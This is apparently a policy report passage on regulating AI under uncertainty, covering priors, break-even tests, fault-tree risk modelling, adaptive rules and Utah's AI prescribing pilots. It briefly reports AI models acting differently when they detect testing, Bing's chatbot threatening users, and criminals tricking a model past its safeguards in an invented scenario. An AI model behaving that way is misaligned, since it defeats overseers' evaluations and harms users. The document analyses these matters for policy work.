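Statisticians call such a starting estimate a prior, and Bayes's rule is the formula for updating it with new evidence. Suppose the official holds the 1 percent about as firmly as someone who had seen one cancer among 100 workers. If another 500 exposed workers stay healthy for long enough, the estimate falls to 1 in 600, or 0.167 percent, and the benefits of the masks barely exceed their cost. After a few more healthy workers, the cost would be greater. A prior can also give a regulator reason to hold back. If experts have long considered a chemical harmless and one study links it to cancer, Masur and Posner think it may be reasonable to doubt the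 study.

They propose that agencies revisit their estimates after, say, one or five years, and repeal or amend any rule that no longer passes. OMB's reviewers would check how accurate each agency's guesses had been and give less deference to agencies with a poor record. They would also step in when two agencies valued the same harm differently.

Masur and Posner concede that officials could pick figures to justify a rule they already wanted, but reply that people can't avoid relying on priors, and that reviewers can test a prior once it is published. They also think that assuming zero is more arbitrary than guessing. No study can establish how often people will use drones to spy on strangers at home, but the number is clearly above zero.

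The proposal suits substance X much better than it suits a global catastrophe. With substance X, the official can learn from whether workers fall ill. A clean record is only weak evidence about the risk of a very rare catastrophe, so an agency would have to update mostly on indirect evidence, such as near misses and test results, and judge how much weight to give it.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis requires less of the regulator. The agency calculates how large a rule's benefit must be to cover its cost, then judges only whether the true benefit is likely to be larger. Sunstein gives the example of a $100 million rule, perhaps on cybersecurity, with benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The agency should adopt the rule even though nobody can say which part of that range is most likely, because the lowest figure still exceeds the cost. The method can also give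 regulators a reason not to act. A ban on a new technology would be a mistake, for example, if the technology does $500 million of damage but brings at least $600 million in benefits.

For a catastrophe, it helps to put the test in terms of probability. A rule that costs *C* and reduces the probability of a loss *L* by Δ*p* is worth adopting if

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently Δ*p* > *C*/*L*.

A rule that costs $1 billion and could avert a $1 trillion loss breaks even if it cuts the probability of that loss by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. At the same cost, a rule that halved the risk would break even at a starting probability of 0.2 percent, while one that removed only a tenth of it would need a starting probability of 1 percent. People who argue for a rule therefore need to show how much it would reduce the danger, as well as that the danger is large.

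The method gives no answer when the plausible range spans the threshold. If the billion-dollar rule might cut the probability by anything from 0.001 to 1 percentage point, the agency still doesn't know whether to adopt it. Sunstein accepts that break-even analysis can't solve a harder case, in which the costs and benefits of a technology could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion and nobody can assign probabilities.

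Extreme losses cause a different problem. At the $3.75 million per death that NHTSA used for stability control, the death of all eight billion people would be a loss of about $30 quadrillion. A $1 billion rule would then break even by cutting the probability of extinction by one in 30 million. Nobody can detect an effect that small, or even tell its direction. A licensing rule might reduce the risk by that much, or increase it by driving the work to a less careful country.

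Masur and Posner call break-even analysis pointless. Sunstein imagines a $200 million clean-water rule whose benefits nobody can specify. If it improved only 20 small and little-used bodies of water, each would have to yield $10 million in benefits, which seems implausible. If it improved 200,000 popular ones, $1,000 each would be enough. Masur and Posner reply that the agency can't judge whether either figure is plausible without estimating what people gain from cleaner water, so it should publish that estimate. They are right that the agency needs an estimate, but break-even analysis lets people with very different estimates agree on a decision. If one expert thinks the billion-dollar rule would cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points and another thinks 2, both can support it.

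### Building a number for an AI accident

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. They break the accident into steps and estimate the likelihood of each one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how to adapt the method to advanced AI. It criticizes published estimates for mostly measuring what a model can do. A test score may indicate a source of danger, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to cause harm with the model, or how much harm.

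Analysts start with a scenario, a chain of events that leads from the source of danger to the harm. In an invented example, criminals use an AI model to attack a regional electricity company and black out a city, causing a $10 billion loss. The analysts then draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the blackout to the events that could combine to cause it. Here, a criminal group must attempt the attack, it must get a model's help despite the safeguards, and the company's defences must fail. If these events are independent, the analysts multiply their probabilities.

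The group could get help either by tricking the developer's model or by using a copy without safeguards. If the first has a 30 percent chance of working and the second 10 percent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37 percent.

No record supplies these figures, so the analysts ask specialists for them, using a structured procedure called expert elicitation. Touzet and colleagues recommend a varied panel, so that individual biases partly cancel out, and training in calibration, so that events an expert calls 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. They also recommend a formal protocol such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and then revise their own. The panel might produce figures like these:

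| Step (invented figures) | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| A group attempts the attack in a given year | 20% | 10–40% |
| It gets a model's help despite the safeguards | 37% | 25–55% |
| The company's defences fail | 5% | 1–25% |
| **Blackout in a given year** | **0.37%** | **0.06–2.2%** |

The range in the last row comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each step from the experts' range, multiplies the three values, and repeats this thousands of times. The calculation assumes each range follows a log-normal distribution, a common skewed shape. The average result is about 0.67 percent, well above the middle estimate, because a minority of very high results pulls it up. The expected loss is therefore about $67 million a year, compared with $37 million using the middle estimates alone.

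Multiplying is also valid only if the steps are independent, and Touzet and colleagues warn that published work tends to leave out the links between them. Suppose half of the groups are skilled, with a 64 percent chance of getting the model's help and a 9 percent chance of beating the company's defences, while the rest have chances of 10 percent and 1 percent. The averages are still 37 and 5 percent, but the chance of a blackout rises from 0.37 to 0.59 percent because the groups more likely to get help are also more likely to beat the defences.

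Finally, the regulator compares the result with a risk threshold, the highest probability of a given harm that society will tolerate. If the threshold for this blackout were 0.1 percent a year, the middle estimate would be almost four times the threshold, but the bottom of the range would be below it. The regulator therefore has to specify in advance whether the middle estimate, the average or a cautious upper figure must meet the threshold. Touzet and colleagues suggest one framework in which developers would have to do the modelling, independent experts would audit it, and regulators would make the comparison. They leave the threshold to policymakers, since it depends on how much risk people will accept.

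A fault tree can be useful even to people who distrust its total estimate. In this example, stopping every attempt to trick the model would cut the chance of a blackout from 0.37 to 0.10 percent, whereas removing every unguarded copy would cut it only to 0.30 percent. That comparison holds even if the experts were wrong about how often groups attack, as long as they were roughly right about the two routes. But to find out how much danger AI adds, the analysts would have to subtract the attacks that would have succeeded without it, and the data on those are poor too.

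Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet offer similar guarantees, because they train their models instead of designing them part by part, and nobody fully understands the result. A company can use a risk model as evidence in a safety case, but the argument would have to rely more on probabilities than it does in those industries.

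### Imagining accidents nobody has listed

A fault tree starts from an accident that someone has already thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the central limitation of risk analysis for advanced AI. They sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows", which other writers call ignorance. Deliberate speculation can move some events out of this last class before they happen.

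Their model is a more elaborate version of frequency times severity. If catastrophes of type *k* happen λ*ₖ* times a year on average and cost ξ*ₖ* each, the expected yearly loss is the sum of λ*ₖ*ξ*ₖ* over all types. An analyst who relies only on the historical record in effect assigns zero loss to every type that has not yet happened. The essayist Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen. Adding imagined catastrophes makes the total more complete, but it helps only if their estimated frequencies and costs are reasonable.

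Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed story of one catastrophe and send it to insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost, and revise their estimates as real events occur. The agency combines their estimates, publishes them with the story, and repeats the process with another story. In one of the paper's stories, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and spread it on the New York subway.

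The paper's model supports keeping the writers independent of the underwriters. There is also a psychological reason to do so. People tend to overestimate the probability of events they can picture vividly, so someone who has spent weeks imagining a disaster is a poor judge of how likely it is.

The US government already does something similar for terrorism by requiring insurers, under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One request for data described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September 2023, with the wind blowing from the southwest. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical claims. No such attack has happened, but the description was specific enough for insurers to produce figures.

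The data call is only a partial precedent, however, because it covered losses and not probability, which is usually harder to estimate without a record. A detailed scenario helps insurers estimate the losses but makes the probability harder to interpret. The chance of a bomb at that exact corner at that exact time is practically zero, so underwriters would have to treat the scenario as an example of a much wider class of attacks. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details matter for defining that class. If two classes overlap, adding their probabilities counts the same danger twice.

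### False precision and harms that resist counting

Critics of all these methods say that a number gives a guess more authority than it deserves. Jon Elster pointed out that a political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked whether anyone would consider acting on it. Touzet and colleagues share some of this concern and warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise.

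The EPA made a similar argument on 12 January 2026, when it released its analysis of a rule on emissions from combustion turbines. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), the agency said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said its earlier practice had often given the public "a false sense of precision". E&E News reported in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* that the agency's 2024 proposal for the turbines had estimated the health benefits at up to $670 million. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) said the agency still considered and valued people's health.

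In the meantime, the agency reports only the change in emissions. The Salata Institute's *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution* objects that this reveals almost nothing about health unless analysts link it to what people breathe. Researchers have studied fine particles for decades, so an agency that finds estimates of their health effects too uncertain to publish could hardly accept an estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI.

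The risk of false precision is a better reason to publish a range than to publish no estimate. A single figure of 0.37 percent for the blackout would mislead people, but a range of 0.06 to 2.2 percent would show how little the experts knew, and people could still run a break-even test at both ends. The range also depends on judgement, and the true figure may lie outside it if the whole panel shares a mistake.

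No range can cover accidents that nobody has listed, so if the estimates for the listed scenarios are sound, their total is a minimum. It can show that a risk is too high but not that it is low enough. A regulator could reasonably use that total to justify a restriction and still refuse to accept it from a developer as proof of safety.

Some people object to putting a price on certain harms, such as the loss of privacy or dignity. Masur and Posner would require a figure even for these. Sometimes an agency has a price but can't estimate how many harms a rule would prevent. When the US Justice Department issued rules to reduce rape in prisons, at a cost of $468.5 million a year, it estimated the monetary benefit of preventing one rape. It declined to estimate the total benefit because it lacked the information to say how many rapes the rules would prevent. An agency that can estimate the number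 of harms prevented but considers a price offensive could publish that number alone and let legislators decide whether the protection is worth the money.

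## The case for waiting for evidence

Others argue that if nobody can say how likely a harm is, a government should let the technology develop, enforce existing laws, and write new rules once it can see what has gone wrong. Even Circular A-4 lets agencies consider deferring a decision while they gather more information.

### What early rules can get wrong

Officials who regulate early often have to guess at the cause of a problem. *Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, gives the example of a facial recognition system that misidentifies people of one race more often than others. A regulator in a hurry might make companies hire auditors to correct the mistakes. But if the system was trained on too few pictures of that group, the mistakes would continue. The institute wants regulators to show that a substantial problem exists and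 understand its cause before they choose a remedy.

Regulators who act early also tend to write rules around the designs of their day. In 1865 the British Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Legislators had heavy steam engines in mind. When light petrol cars arrived in the 1890s, the speed limit applied to them too, until Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896. Rules that single out AI models by the computing power used to train them may be becoming outdated in the same way.

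Compliance usually takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A rule that costs every developer $2 million a year takes a fifth of the revenue of a $10 million company and 0.02 percent of the revenue of a $10 billion one. Established firms can also benefit when regulators keep rivals out. Thierer (2016) complains in *Permissionless Innovation* that taxi commissions across the United States tried to stop Uber and Lyft. Legislators can exempt small companies, though, so this is a stronger objection to careless rules than to early ones.

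The lost benefits are harder to see. In 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test, and at first let only limited information back on the market. The agency feared that customers would act on wrong results, such as by having unnecessary surgery. A customer who did so might well complain, but someone who would have learned about a real danger from the test never finds out what they missed, so officials hear mostly about harm from products they allow. This is a good reason to count lost benefits, but Masur and Posner found that agencies often fail to count the benefits of rules as well.

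### Who has to prove the case

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, believes governments should allow experiments with new technologies by default and step in only when someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. He thinks they can deal with other problems as they arise. Thierer calls this approach "permissionless innovation". It reverses the Wingspread Statement by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. The main argument for it is that people learn what a technology does by using it, and usually find ways to adapt.

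Thierer says this is "not an absolutist position". He says precaution might make sense for harms that are highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and that governments are right to restrict uranium and bazookas.

The philosopher Max More drew up a similar rule after a 2004 online summit held by the Extropy Institute, a group that promoted using technology to extend human abilities. *The Proactionary Principle* asks decision-makers to estimate what people would lose without a technology, and to treat natural dangers as seriously as man-made ones. It says they should consider restrictions only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity", and should give less weight to harm that people could adapt to. More prefers compensation and repair to prohibition, and argues that a society that had always followed the precautionary principle would have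 had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

Both tests require a probability estimate, which a regulator lacks without a record of losses. Governments restricted uranium and bazookas after people had seen what they could do. A catastrophe caused by AI would be irreversible, but nobody can show that it is highly probable or near. More's priorities conflict here, because he ranks irreversible harms above temporary ones, but also immediate threats above distant ones and more certain threats above less certain ones. A regulator who applied either test strictly would probably not act on a tail risk, however large it was.

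Trial and error is an excellent way to learn when the errors are survivable. Thierer accepts this limit and would stop an experiment whose potential harm was catastrophic enough. He therefore disagrees with people who favour precaution partly about how much evidence of a possible catastrophe should be enough to stop an experiment.

*How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) proposed a pause on AI regulation. In May 2025 a House committee advanced a bill with a ten-year ban on state AI rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the ban would stop states from reacting to new problems and risked freezing policy for a decade (EFF). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws, according to Roll Call's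 *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

A ban on state rules goes well beyond waiting for evidence. States that try different rules are also running experiments, and by Thierer's reasoning people should learn from those too. Thierer answers that a patchwork of state laws raises costs for everyone and burdens small businesses most (StateScoop). Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*, also urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework. Heavier federal rules look unlikely for now because any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

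### Dealing with harm after it happens

Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, starts from Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under the usual approach to AI governance, companies identify risks and manage them. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that nobody has the knowledge this requires. Generative AI produces endlessly varied output, and people use it inside unpredictable institutions, so no procedure can prevent harms that nobody foresaw. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that governments should write rules for particular uses of AI and arrange in advance how to remedy harm, perhaps through insurance. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) adds that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as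 much as managing risks from the most advanced models.

A compensation scheme is one of the few proposals that still works when nobody knows what could go wrong, because it doesn't require a list of possible accidents. But someone must be able to pay, and the damage must be the kind that money can repair. Insurers are already reducing their coverage of AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

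People who want to wait also point out that existing law applies to companies whether or not their products use AI. In testimony to a House committee, Thierer cited civil rights law, product recalls, the law on defective products, court-made remedies and the ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the last of these. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A developer that advertised safeguards it did not have could be acting deceptively. Releasing a product likely to injure its users could be unfair even before anyone was hurt.

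The FTC launched its latest investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each 50-page subpoena asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. If investigators find a violation, the agency can negotiate a settlement or bring a case. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

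This supports the case for waiting in one important respect, because the FTC needed no AI statute to demand internal records of safety incidents. It also has a separate power to study markets, which it can use without suspecting a violation. In September 2025 it voted 3–0 to use that power to order seven chatbot companies to explain, among other things, how they limited harm to children.

Existing law is slow, however. Such studies can take years, and by September 2025 the agency had been examining since 2023 whether ChatGPT broke consumer protection law, according to Claims Journal (2025). The law on deception also depends on what a company tells its customers, so a developer that promises less about safety faces less liability. It is much less clear that a consumer protection agency could stop a company from releasing a model because the model might help someone make a weapon.

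Broad powers don't necessarily lead to the light regulation that Thierer wants, either. The FTC has proposed treating a company as deceptive if it distorts its AI's output for undisclosed ideological ends. A developer may find it harder to predict how officials will use a general ban on unfairness than to follow a specific rule about testing.

### Resilience

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan can sound as if they favour waiting. They have called it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from very advanced AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that organisations adopt AI slowly, partly because it often fails in real conditions. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

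In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. They propose a range of defences against its dangers, of which aligning the models is only one, and say resilience "must become central".

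Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains what resilience would involve. Governments could prepare for cyberattacks by paying for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, and by rewarding people who report flaws in their software. They could also improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials more closely to guard against biological attacks.

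Improving security differs from waiting because the government has to spend money before the harm occurs. Howell's proposal mainly deals with the consequences of an attack, whereas better security can prevent one from succeeding. A regulator doesn't have to know how much danger AI adds, because a well-defended hospital is safer from attackers whether or not they use AI. The historical record of ordinary cyberattacks can help justify the spending.

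Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this to restricting the models because they expect restrictions to fail. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because it feared criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

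The two researchers also want deeper changes to institutions. If AI finds promising drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will delay the cures, so Kapoor and colleagues would look for quicker ways to test drugs. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and those who think only about slowing the technology.

Defenders have to build resilience faster than the threat grows, and there are signs that they are not doing so. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Slow adoption does little to limit attacks, because attackers can use AI against a hospital without making the organisational changes a hospital needs to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this, and admit that the federal government is not known for the patient coordination their plan requires.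 They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A delay of a few months is much more useful if hospitals use it to fix their systems, so some restrictions can work together with resilience. But better security and faster repair would not help after a catastrophe that nobody survived.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the demand for proof

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues (2025) reply to people who want more evidence before regulating by setting three quotations side by side. The first is about tobacco: in 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In the second, from 1990, Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from a 2024 letter by Zoe Lofgren and other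 members of Congress, who opposed a California AI bill partly because they thought it focused on hypothetical risks.

In the earlier debates, industries promoted research that cast doubt on the danger, which delayed regulation for years. Casper and colleagues see similar conditions in AI. Companies fund much of the research and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down dangers, since an opponent could use the documents in court. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on existing law, because the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a company from creating the evidence a later investigation would need.

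Casper and colleagues separate rules that limit what AI developers may do from rules that make them document their work, report on it and open it to inspection. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is the first kind of rule and requiring a nutrition label is the second. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone limits, but consider it a reason to adopt the second kind of rule now. Their 15 suggestions include registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

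Tobacco is a poor parallel for a catastrophe that has never happened. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that it caused the disease in men, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. The comparison is a good one for AI-assisted fraud, which is already hurting people.

Climate change in 1990 is a closer comparison to AI. Scientists expected serious warming but could not yet clearly separate the human effect on the climate from natural variation. Singer correctly argued that much was uncertain, but he was wrong to treat that as a sufficient reason to wait. The two cases still differ, because climate scientists already understood how carbon dioxide traps heat, while nobody has a comparably well-tested theory of how dangerous a future AI system will be.

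Defenders of waiting can also object to the choice of cases. Tobacco and fossil fuels are famous because the warnings proved right. Someone who had demanded more evidence about recombinant DNA in 1974 would look sensible today. People who warn of risks can also have a stake in the outcome, since, as Thierer notes, alarming research attracts funding and companies exaggerate dangers to sell protection from them. AI companies also have not behaved quite like tobacco companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called for regulation of the most powerful systems, although a sceptic could see that as an attempt to burden smaller rivals.

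Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy because five of its seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. The authors should have disclosed them, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. The article's lead author, Rishi Bommasani, now joins Kapoor and Narayanan in calling for resilience. The article called for strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and a duty to report incidents is not really one of those.

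Companies may still fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that if the reports persuade legislators to go further, the evidence will have served its purpose. The two sides agree more on this point than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan say that they and people who consider AI far more dangerous both support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, and they complain that the federal government has yet to take concrete action on these measures.

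## The case for rules designed to collect evidence

Both sides of that debate want better data on how AI goes wrong. Some specialists think regulators should write the first rules for any new technology mainly to produce such data, and revise them as the data comes in. They call this adaptive regulation. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, define it as a process that lets regulators learn and modify policy over time, using data they collect and analyse. Legislators can amend any law, but a planned adaptive rule includes a means of revision from the start, such as a review date or a condition that triggers stricter requirements.

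### Wiener's four features

Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar at Duke University, develops the argument in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026). He thinks emerging technologies often share four features: regulators know little about them at first, the technologies keep changing, they may bring extreme harms or benefits, and people may react to a rule in ways that weaken it.

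Wiener argues that adaptive regulation should be the default because information is scarce and change is fast. An agency that writes one permanent rule at the start has to base it on less information than it will have later. Regular revision lets the agency correct rules that are too weak or too strict, as NIH did when it relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA.

Wiener treats tail risks separately because regulators shouldn't rely on trial and error to learn about catastrophes. He wants them to specify which extreme outcomes worry them and use scenarios to plan for those outcomes in advance. The stories that Carpenter and colleagues would send to insurance underwriters are one way to do this. But a scenario doesn't determine how strict regulators should be in the meantime. Someone who favours adaptive regulation of AI still has to decide whether the first rules should come close to a moratorium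 or impose almost no restrictions.

Wiener calls a risk "reactive" when the technology or its operators may respond to regulation. A developer might get around a rule, for example, by redesigning a model so that it falls just outside a legal definition. AI technology can also react itself, since some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Wiener recommends preparing to cope with the harm as well as trying to prevent it, which is similar to the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan favour.

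### Review dates and triggers

The simplest adaptive rules are reviewed on a fixed schedule. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a state department to recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of the models and companies the law covers. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies review their controls on AI every three or six months, looking at incidents, near misses and model updates.

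Agencies often put such reviews off. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years, but the agency took nine years to finish its first review of the fine-particle standard it set in 1997. Environmental groups have repeatedly sued to force overdue reviews. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), one reason for the delays is that agreement on a rule is hard to reach, so institutions tend to keep the rule even when new evidence suggests changing it.

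A legislature can force a review with a sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless legislators renew it. But opponents can then end a useful rule just by blocking a vote. Even a review held on time achieves little if nobody has collected data since the last one.

An if-then trigger replaces the date with a condition. Xavier suggests that stricter access controls, independent review or suspension should start automatically if certain capabilities, incidents or signs of misuse appear. For example, a law could require an outside review of any model that gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist could still support the law, because sceptics would expect it to impose almost no burden. Xavier acknowledges that the proposal has not been tested empirically.

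Choosing what should trigger a rule is the hard part. A trigger tied to deaths comes too late for the first victims and, in a large enough catastrophe, for everyone. A trigger tied to AI capabilities can come earlier, but only if tests detect those capabilities. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, although training thresholds of this kind are becoming outdated.

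An expert group advising Governor Gavin Newsom at his request anticipated this problem. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the group advised legislators to provide a way to replace a threshold's metric as well as its number. It also recommended several forms of "evidence-generating policy", including a system for reporting harm after release.

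Rules that keep changing are harder to follow. The EU AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards, many of which are still missing. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of this uncertainty is necessary, because regulators and companies learn what a requirement should mean by trying to apply it. If officials fixed the meaning too early, this learning would stop. But the paper also cites surveys in which legal uncertainty made companies hesitate to invest. A regulator can reduce this hesitation by announcing in advance when the rules may change and what evidence would change them.

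### What financial sandboxes have shown

A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which a company offers a product under limits while the regulator observes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known one in 2016. In it, firms test new financial services on a limited number of real customers, with safeguards the FCA has agreed to.

The FCA reported in 2017 that about 90 percent of the firms that finished testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements later found that firms raised 15 percent more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox than firms that had not entered, and were 50 percent more likely to raise any. The FCA chooses promising firms, which could alone explain the difference, so the economists also compared early entrants with firms that the FCA admitted later and found similar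 results.

This is decent evidence that a sandbox helps start-ups find investors. But neither study measured whether customers lost less money, or whether the FCA wrote better rules because of what it saw in the sandbox. Those two outcomes are the main reasons to use a sandbox to gather evidence about risk.

Sandboxes can also mislead the regulator. Companies that volunteer and know officials are watching may behave better than the rest of the industry. An office that has promoted a trial may be reluctant to call it a failure. A long enough trial also amounts to an exemption. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers get waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

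The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox for AI. In principle, national authorities and the EU's AI Office pass sandbox results and incident reports to the European Commission, which can adjust the rules. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues note that the Digital Omnibus, a recent package of amendments, has already changed the sandbox provisions.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office studies how people use AI in the state and recommends changes to the law. It can also work with an industry's regulator to temporarily adjust a rule for one product.

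In October 2026 the office approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and does not cover severe acne.

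If the physicians find no serious error in the pilot's first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent under the zero-event bound. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6 percent, and at that rate Nolla would make 60 serious errors in treating 10,000 people. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of not appearing among the first 500.

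Even these bounds hold only if the physicians notice every serious error. A reviewer who sees the same photographs as the AI may make the same wrong diagnosis. Reviews done within a day will miss harm that takes months to appear, and no single patient's file would show bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic cream. A patient who no longer visits a dermatologist may also miss an appointment where a doctor would have noticed a suspicious mole. The first 500 patients may also differ from later ones, and the company may change the model.

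"No serious error" also needs a definition. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases, so a physician might disagree with three or four of the first 100 prescriptions. Some of those disagreements will be matters of taste. Human doctors also make mistakes, so the state needs to know their error rate on similar patients to judge whether the AI is better or worse.

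Utah asks applicants to propose benchmarks for moving to the next phase and a procedure for returning to an earlier one if results worsen, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. Each pilot therefore has a small set of if-then triggers. In the company Legion's pilot, the AI must reach more than 98 percent agreement with physicians in the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent in the next 1,000, the department says. The first test allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of only 97 percent would pass it about 13 percent of the time, so the longer second test is important.

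Utah's pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, started earlier and has produced some results. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10 percent at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If ten patients were seriously harmed by wrong renewals, a 10 percent sample would miss all ten about a third of the time. After two monthly reports, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

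Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians over the first five months. But the sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board had signed a letter objecting to the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

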